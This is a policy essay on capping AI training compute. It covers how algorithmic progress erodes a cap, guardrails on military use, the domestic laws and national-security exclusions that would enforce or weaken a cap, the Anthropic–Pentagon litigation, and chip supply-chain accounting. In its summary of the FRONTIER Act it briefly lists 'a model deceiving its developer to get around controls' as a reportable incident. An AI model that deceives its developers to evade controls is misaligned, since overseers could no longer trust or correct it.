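The prohibition would affect work already routine in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 existing models exceeded the cap. The draft lets people keep running these models, because developers have published many of them and nobody could recall the copies. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop large modifications. The technical body could grant exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even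 above the cap. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but starts regulation at 10²¹. It is also stricter about existing systems, because it would ban possessing or using any above the ceiling. Laws in force set thresholds ten to a hundred times higher than the two drafts' ceiling, with much milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. Developers may still train models above either threshold, but they take on duties such as assessing risks or publishing a safety framework.

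### How better methods erode a cap

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run at a fixed cap of C FLOP achieves what would have taken C × gᵗ FLOP with the old methods, which is its effective compute. Scher and colleagues use g = 3, from a 2024 study, so a fixed cap allows 3³ = 27 times as much effective compute after three years.

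The latest published range is much wider. Barnett, writing in August 2026, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 by tracking the falling price of reaching a given test score with open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result beside two others of roughly 3 and 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

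*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate that a year of better methods raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by 6. It places models on a common capability scale and finds that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, gaining 0.168 units each time compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72). Better methods add 0.297 units a year with no extra compute, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. A second calculation, which follows only the models with the best methods at each date, gives a factor of about 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

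The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level, then averages across levels using subjective weights. The figure measures how fast developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. That is the relevant rate if a cap is meant to keep a known ability out of reach, but the choice of weights makes the result less certain.

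The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The third column shows what the cap would have to be after three years to allow no more capability than it did at the start. The fourth shows how long the cap would take to fall to 10²² FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s can reach in a week.

| Yearly gain | Effective compute under a fixed cap after 3 years | Equivalent cap after 3 years | Time until the equivalent cap is 10²² |
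|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 729 times | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

A cap on training compute slows development even as better methods erode it. The safety report finds that developers have increased the training compute of the largest models about fivefold a year, a rate that multiplies it by 125 over three years. A fixed cap stops that growth, so models improve only through better methods.

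A compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, part of the apparent yearly progress came from growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers from this that the gains would have been much smaller without that growth.

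This is a good reason not to extend the table far into the future, but it does little to justify leaving a cap unchanged. The finding relies partly on extrapolation and stops at 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap on training. It also warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

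The proposed remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. In the earlier treaty draft, a conference of the parties would review the cap at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would allow faster changes by letting the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. A government that had just found a better method would have a motive to use that veto.

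Each reduction in the training cap would also bring more people under the treaty, because the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would have to shrink with the cap to keep the same assurance. If training methods became 3 times more efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Inspectors who began with data centres would soon be responsible for single chips, and later for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They set their initial cap below the level they considered dangerous in 2025, but better methods reduce that margin every year.

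This is why the draft bans research, although it concedes that doing so is "normally a bad idea". Barnett thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. If a ban reduced the yearly gain from 6 times to 1.5 times, a fixed cap would allow about 3.4 times as much effective compute after three years, instead of 216 times as much. So a cap meant to last for years depends on a research ban, which is much harder to verify than the cap. A cap meant to last only a year or two could work without the ban, provided both governments understood it was temporary.

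### Guardrails on use

Rules about use avoid the problem of choosing a unit. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for restricting a weapon early, prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't limit the number or power of lasers, so it doesn't affect surgeons and surveyors. Better technology doesn't weaken such a rule the way it weakens a compute cap, because blinding someone with a more efficient laser is just as illegal.

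A drawback of most guardrails on military use is that breaches leave little evidence for outsiders to find. If a treaty required an officer to approve every strike, the armed forces would hold the approval records and could alter them. They could also remove the human step with a software update. Foreign observers might find evidence of a breach in a captured drone, a defector's account, or an attack that continued after jamming had cut the link to its operator, but mostly after the harm was done.

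A guardrail can still be worth agreeing on when governments have their own reasons to keep it. If undetected cheating in the repeated game is worth only 3.2 instead of 5, and the ordinary case is otherwise unchanged, a detection rate of about 1 percent a year is enough to deter it. Human control of nuclear launches plausibly fits this description, since few leaders would want a program to start a nuclear war without them. An agreement would mainly reassure each side about the other's plans. It would also give each government's officers and lawyers a rule to cite when someone proposed to automate launch decisions.

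A rule requiring human control of non-nuclear strikes is less likely to hold. In peacetime an army loses little by keeping an officer in charge, but in a war against an enemy that jams its radio links, a drone that needs permission may be useless. Leaders then gain more from cheating just when they care least about the future of the agreement. This is a reason to define the nuclear rule first and separately. The Shenzhen understanding does not do this, and refers only loosely to military decisions.

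Guardrails also cover dangers that a compute cap misses. Software that recognises a vehicle and steers a drone into it can take far less than 10²² FLOP to train, so even the strict draft treaty would let anyone build it without approval. But a rule about strikes would not slow the training of a more capable general system, so a government that accepted the rule instead of a cap because it was easier to sign would do nothing about that danger.

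## How domestic law would impose a limit, and whether it holds the state's own agencies

Each country would need a domestic law to impose an AI cap. Most states have long experience of imposing such laws on companies. They have had less success imposing them on their own armed forces and intelligence agencies, which worry rivals most.

### Turning a promise into a crime

Many treaties have no direct effect in American courts. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that such a treaty becomes enforceable domestic law only when Congress passes a statute to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a typical case. It requires each party to prohibit anyone on its territory, under criminal law, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to set up a national authority that deals with the treaty's inspectors. Congress passed the necessary statute in 1998, making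 possession of a chemical weapon a felony that can carry a life sentence. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set quantities must file declarations. International inspectors may visit their plants, but they need a warrant if the owner refuses.

The same statute lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty has no such exception. Congress added it to domestic law, though the United States had not negotiated it with any other country.

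A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training would need similar legal provisions. The statute would have to define a training run so that a developer could not split one run in two and declare each half separately. Operators of large clusters would need a licence, and to get one they would have to declare their chips and planned runs. Licence holders would have to keep usage logs, and inspectors could enter the building and compare the logs with the machines. Training above the cap, or lying to an inspector, would be a crime for the company and for the managers who ordered it.

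Licensing would probably enforce the limit better than penalties. If a forbidden model is worth $1 billion to a company and the chance of detection is one half, a fine deters only if it exceeds $2 billion. A regulator who can withhold a licence or shut down a cluster can act before a training run finishes, without estimating the model's value.

### What American law requires of companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws define catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or property damage that could arise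 from a single incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

None of these laws limits the size of the model a developer may train, provided the developer publishes its framework, reports incidents and, in Illinois, hires an auditor. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The laws do make companies keep records that a licensing system would need. But no state could impose these duties on the National Security Agency (NSA), because states cannot regulate federal agencies without the consent of Congress. The federal government has also opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according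 to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Congress has moved slowly. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The most drastic proposal came that month from Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

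*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less sweeping proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors and status | Who tests models | Distinctive power |
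|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat; revised bill | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat; new bill | Independent verifiers | Approval needed before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, all in the House; discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

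In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, proposed a draft of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version narrowed that override to three functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post that calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart". The July version applied to any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and added audits for those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce who would receive incident reports and license the verifiers. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned)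 and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the legal mechanism an international cap would need. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could hold companies to limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include compute. If Congress passed the draft, an administration that agreed a compute cap with China could plausibly use this power to impose the cap on American companies without a new law.

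Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If better methods make training six times more efficient each year, a training run of fixed size would by then be as effective as one about fifteen times larger at the start of that period.

The executive branch already has some control without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of approving releases, and report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The executive can adopt an informal practice faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can drop the practice just as quickly, and foreign governments have no text to judge it against.

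All three proposals are designed to regulate companies. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* describes its subject as frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", a phrase that poorly fits a model that a military laboratory trains for itself and never sells. Even with clear authority, a commerce official would struggle to discipline the Pentagon, because both answer to the president and the Justice Department has long maintained that one executive agency cannot sue another.

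Even when Congress applies a law to the armed forces, it may let the president exempt them. Federal facilities must obey the main hazardous waste statute, but the president may exempt a facility if this is in the "paramount interest" of the country. Former workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued in the 1990s over the burning of toxic waste. In 1995 President Bill Clinton exempted the base from any requirement to disclose classified information about its waste, and the workers lost their case.

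### China's rules and its planned law

China already regulates AI companies more closely than the United States does. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must follow content rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover a military laboratory.

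The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. The announcement included no limit on compute or capabilities. There is also little reason to expect a civilian AI law to cover the armed forces, since the Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the army.

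### The exclusions for national security

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed AI statute, but Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a contractor does the work. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security, which the EU's founding treaty makes their sole responsibility.

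The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army must still follow the Act for the civilian sale, and a military system comes under the Act once a police force uses it for ordinary policing. But a defence ministry could train a model of any size for its own use without having to report it to the EU's regulators.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Another paragraph excludes national defence entirely. Each government decides which activities protect its security, and the convention gives nobody the power to overrule it.

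Such exclusions are easy to defend in a product safety law or a human rights convention, whose drafters were not trying to manage an arms race. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, covers armies because they held the weapons. The exclusions would defeat an AI cap, because if the United States and China copied Article 2(3) into a compute treaty, each could move its largest training runs into a defence ministry and still comply fully.

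The executive branch writes most of the American rules on military AI for itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that barred agencies from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president can replace either document without congressional approval.

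A contract can add restrictions of its own. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after a quarrel over two of them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The terms for their use always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

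Anthropic's objection was partly technical. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

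The department answered that it should not have to fight within limits set by a vendor. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The government later argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". There is also a democratic case for the department's position, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say in a company's terms of use.

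Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

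Two courts heard the case because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. One allows the Defense Department to exclude a supplier from its contracts when an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The other refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and can apply to contracts across the government. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

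In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded the first statute. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum that relied on Anthropic having a back door into deployed systems. The government conceded in court that no such access existed. Lin also pointed out that a supplier could hardly be both a saboteur and so essential that the government might compel it to deliver. Her ruling left the department free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

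The federal appeals court in Washington, which reviewed the designation under the second statute, refused in April to suspend it. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the statute covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic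 as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November.

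The two courts decided whether the government may punish a supplier that objects to the use of its AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, not whether the military may use AI for those purposes. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to buy an unrestricted model elsewhere. The contractual limit was also weak while it lasted. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce the limit technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

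A statute forbidding a particular use would restrict every supplier's models at once, because an "any lawful use" clause does not cover a use that Congress has forbidden. The Pentagon could not avoid the statute by changing vendors, but it could still break the law, reinterpret it or keep a breach secret.

### Four tests of the law

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration supported the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. Congress restricted this aid in a series of measures known as the Boland Amendments. The strictest, passed in October 1984, barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua.

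Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, took over the operation. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, organised weapons deliveries with money from private donors and foreign governments, including about $32 million from Saudi Arabia. He also funded the operation with profits diverted from secret arms sales to Iran. A lawyer for a White House oversight board wrote an opinion that the amendment did not cover the council's staff. The operation collapsed in the autumn of 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales.

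The Boland Amendments carried no criminal penalty of their own. An independent prosecutor charged fourteen people with offenses such as lying to Congress and obstructing investigations, and eleven pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Appeals courts overturned two convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of those charged. A case against a CIA station chief collapsed because the administration refused to release classified evidence.

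The 1978 surveillance statute carried a criminal penalty of up to five years in prison, but it did not stop the NSA's interceptions after September 2001. Government lawyers approved the programme in secret opinions. Once it became public, people who sued had trouble proving that the agency had intercepted their messages, because that information was also secret. The administration put the programme under court orders in January 2007, and nobody went to prison for ordering it. In 2008 Congress authorised much of this kind of surveillance and gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

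The law did bind President Harry Truman in 1952. During the Korean War, Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress, which had considered and rejected granting such a power five years earlier. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the strike he had tried to prevent went ahead and lasted more than seven weeks.

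Congress also got the US Army to destroy its chemical weapons, but this took longer. In 1985 it ordered the Army to destroy its ageing stockpile by 1994, and the Chemical Weapons Convention later added an international deadline. The Army missed both deadlines and destroyed the last munition in Kentucky in July 2023. Some of the delay occurred because local residents opposed burning the weapons and persuaded Congress to require other methods.

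| Case | Secrecy | Money | Outsiders with access | Did officials want the activity? | Did the law hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to the Contras, 1984–86 | High | Foreign and private sources beyond Congress's control | Almost none | Yes | No |
| Warrantless surveillance, 2001–07 | High | Secret budget | A few legislators and judges | Yes | Not for five years |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | None | Little needed | Owners, who could sue | Yes | Yes, within two months |
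| Chemical weapons, 1985–2023 | Low | Congress funded destruction each year | International inspectors and residents | No | Yes, 29 years late |

The chemical weapons case is weak evidence that law can take away something an army values, because some of the old rockets leaked and the Army had already planned to replace them with a newer design. President George H. W. Bush gave up the replacements in 1991. *Youngstown* is better evidence, because Truman wanted the steel mills and still complied with the ruling against him. But the seizure was public, and the owners had a clear injury and the money to sue.

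A forbidden military training run would look more like the first two cases. Officials would want the model, its budget could be secret, and no private citizen would have an obvious injury to sue over. Unlike in those cases, though, the agency would probably have to buy its chips and electricity from private companies, whose employees could notice something unusual. A law could therefore require suppliers to report large sales to congressional committees. It could also forbid agencies to accept compute from contractors or allies outside the approved budget, which is how North got money.

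The four cases cannot show how often agencies comply. They leave out violations that stayed secret and the many plans officials dropped because a lawyer objected.

### Who governs the agencies

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, argues in *National Security and Double Government* (2014) that cases like the surveillance programme reflect how the state normally works. He borrows the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot's idea that Britain's monarchy supplied the ceremony while the cabinet governed. In American security policy, Glennon argues, Congress, the courts and even the president supply much of the public legitimacy, while several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence and related agencies make most of the decisions. He calls these officials the Trumanite network, after Harry Truman, who signed the National Security Act of 1947.

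This arrangement does not require a conspiracy. Officials have secret information and stay in post longer than politicians. They also have reason to exaggerate threats, because they take the blame for missed attacks but seldom for unnecessary precautions. Legislators and judges lack expertise, so they defer to them. Glennon's main evidence is the continuity of policy between presidents. As a candidate, Barack Obama criticised George W. Bush's security policies, but he kept many of them as president.

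If Glennon is right, a statutory AI cap would bind the agencies only as far as they accepted it. But his evidence has other explanations. Obama may have kept Bush's policies because he saw the same threats, or because he feared the political damage from an attack. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that journalists, courts, inspectors general and government lawyers watched the presidency more closely after 2001 than ever before. The Anthropic dispute also fits Glennon's account poorly. Political appointees imposed the blacklisting, even though the Defense Department's own security agency had cleared the company for secret work after vetting it for 18 months and had no supply chain warning in its files before March 2026.

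Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor who once worked in the Pentagon's legal office, examines the role of government lawyers in *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era: Can Law Constrain Power?* (2021). Courts rarely hear disputes about war or intelligence, so these lawyers' interpretation of the law is often final. Hathaway argues that they do constrain decisions, but that the constraint is fragile when nobody outside the executive branch reviews their advice. She wants reforms both inside and outside the executive branch.

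The surveillance programme supports both parts of her argument. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the programme was unlawful. Bush renewed it over their objection, then changed it when senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. Lawyers had forced a change that no court had ordered. But other lawyers had approved the programme for more than two years, and the public knew nothing about either opinion.

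Under an AI cap, such lawyers might have to decide whether two linked training runs count as one, or whether further training of an old model creates a new one. A secret opinion on either question could substantially raise the cap in practice without changing its text. Requiring agencies to send these opinions to Congress, and to the treaty's technical body where secrecy allows, would make it harder to loosen the cap this way.

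### How easily a president can leave

The United States could also lawfully abandon the limit. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the US defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that the president needed congressional consent to end a treaty the Senate had approved. The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979 without settling the question. Four justices thought the question was political and not for the courts to decide, and a fifth thought the case was premature because Congress as a whole had not challenged the president.

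Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority. Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The first Trump administration treated the requirement as unconstitutional and announced the US withdrawal in 2020 without waiting.

In principle, an implementing statute outlasts the treaty, because only Congress can repeal it. If a president left an AI treaty, companies would still need licences unless Congress had written the law to lapse. But a president can decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, on national security grounds, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that instruction while seeking a sale, and the app stayed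 available. A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American cap would have to allow for a president not enforcing it.

### What a rival can learn from Chinese law

An American official reading a Chinese AI law would have less reason to believe that it bound the state's own agencies. The Communist Party leads the courts, the legislature and the army. In 2017 the president of China's Supreme People's Court publicly called on judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. China's Administrative Litigation Law also bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. A Chinese company that lost a licence might be able to appeal, but nobody could ask a Chinese court to stop a forbidden training run in an army laboratory.

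Such a law would still be some evidence that a government meant to comply, because thousands of officials and managers would learn from it what the leadership expected of them, and it would be awkward to cancel quietly. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less likely a cheating government would be to pass the law than an honest one. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing will keep a cap. If an honest government would pass a strict law on companies with probability 0.9 and a cheating one with probability 0.7, passage raises that chance only to 56 percent. If the law also opened military data centres to foreign inspectors, and the probability of passage stayed at 0.9 for an honest government but fell to 0.1 for a cheating one, the chance would rise to 90 percent. The same arithmetic applies when Beijing judges an American statute.

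A one-party state can impose a limit on companies more quickly, because no opposition can block it and no court is likely to suspend it. China imposed such a limit in 2021 when it banned cryptocurrency mining, which uses buildings full of specialised chips. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a British research group, estimated that China's share of the computing power behind Bitcoin fell from about two fifths that spring to zero in July. By September it was back above a fifth, much of it apparently from miners operating in secret.

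## Controlling the inputs

Input control targets the machines and materials needed for a technology, whereas China's ban on cryptocurrency mining left the miners with their machines. This approach suits technologies whose finished product is easy to hide or copy. A nuclear warhead fits in a lorry, and anyone with access to a trained AI model can copy it onto a few drives in hours. But enriching uranium and making advanced chips both take large, expensive plants that few organisations can build. If outsiders can account for everything those plants produce, they can limit how many warheads can be built or forbidden training runs carried out, without having to find the warheads or the runs.

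### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most developed system of this kind. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must place all their peaceful nuclear material under its safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises are exempt, though each has offered some civilian plants for inspection.

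A state starts by declaring what nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant is designed. It then reports every later change. Plant operators measure what enters and leaves, and periodically stop work to take a physical inventory. The accounts should balance:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras in storage halls and on seals that nobody can open without leaving a trace. When they return, they compare the plant's records with the material on site by counting items, weighing containers, taking samples and examining the seals for tampering. If a seal is broken, the material must be recounted, although the break doesn't prove theft.

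Inspectors also need to know how much material must be missing before it matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its usual targets for how quickly to detect a diversion reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
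|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that skilled designers could build a bomb with far less, and that the IAEA should cut its figures to about an eighth of what they were.

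Accounting works well for sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for powders and solutions, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the pipes. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its Tokai plant after a quarter of a century of operation, and attributed the gap mainly to waste and measurement error. Large plants therefore need more frequent balances as well as seals and cameras.

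The accounts also cover only material that a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print an AI chip's finest circuits onto a silicon wafer. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to produce almost all of the world's most advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base. Designers such as Nvidia sell the finished chips to cloud companies or to firms that assemble servers.

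| Stage | Main firms | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Licence for each machine and its servicing |
| Processors | TSMC | Count of wafers and working processors |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Count of stacks, compared with chips packaged |
| Packaging | TSMC | Serial number and registry entry for each chip |
| Sale | Nvidia, AMD, server assemblers | Licence and check on the buyer |
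| Data centre | Cloud companies and many smaller owners | Physical count and location check |

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated these stages are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography scores 10,000, packaging 8,100 (one firm has about 90 percent) and memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, so chips become harder to follow after sale. China has similar leverage over gallium, a metal used in electronics. It produces almost all the world's supply, and the index for gallium is about 9,800.

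Inspectors could check the output of one production stage against that of another. Each of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips contains eight stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered eight million stacks for these chips, the packaging plants should have produced about a million chips, minus spoiled ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes public estimates of how much memory, packaging and advanced processor capacity the leading designers use. Inspectors could use these estimates for a rough check of this kind.

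Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. They argue that if tracking failed, governments could halt production, because few plants are involved and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. They assess only the engineering, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and they are not as optimistic about chips that companies have already sold.

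### How many chips exist

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

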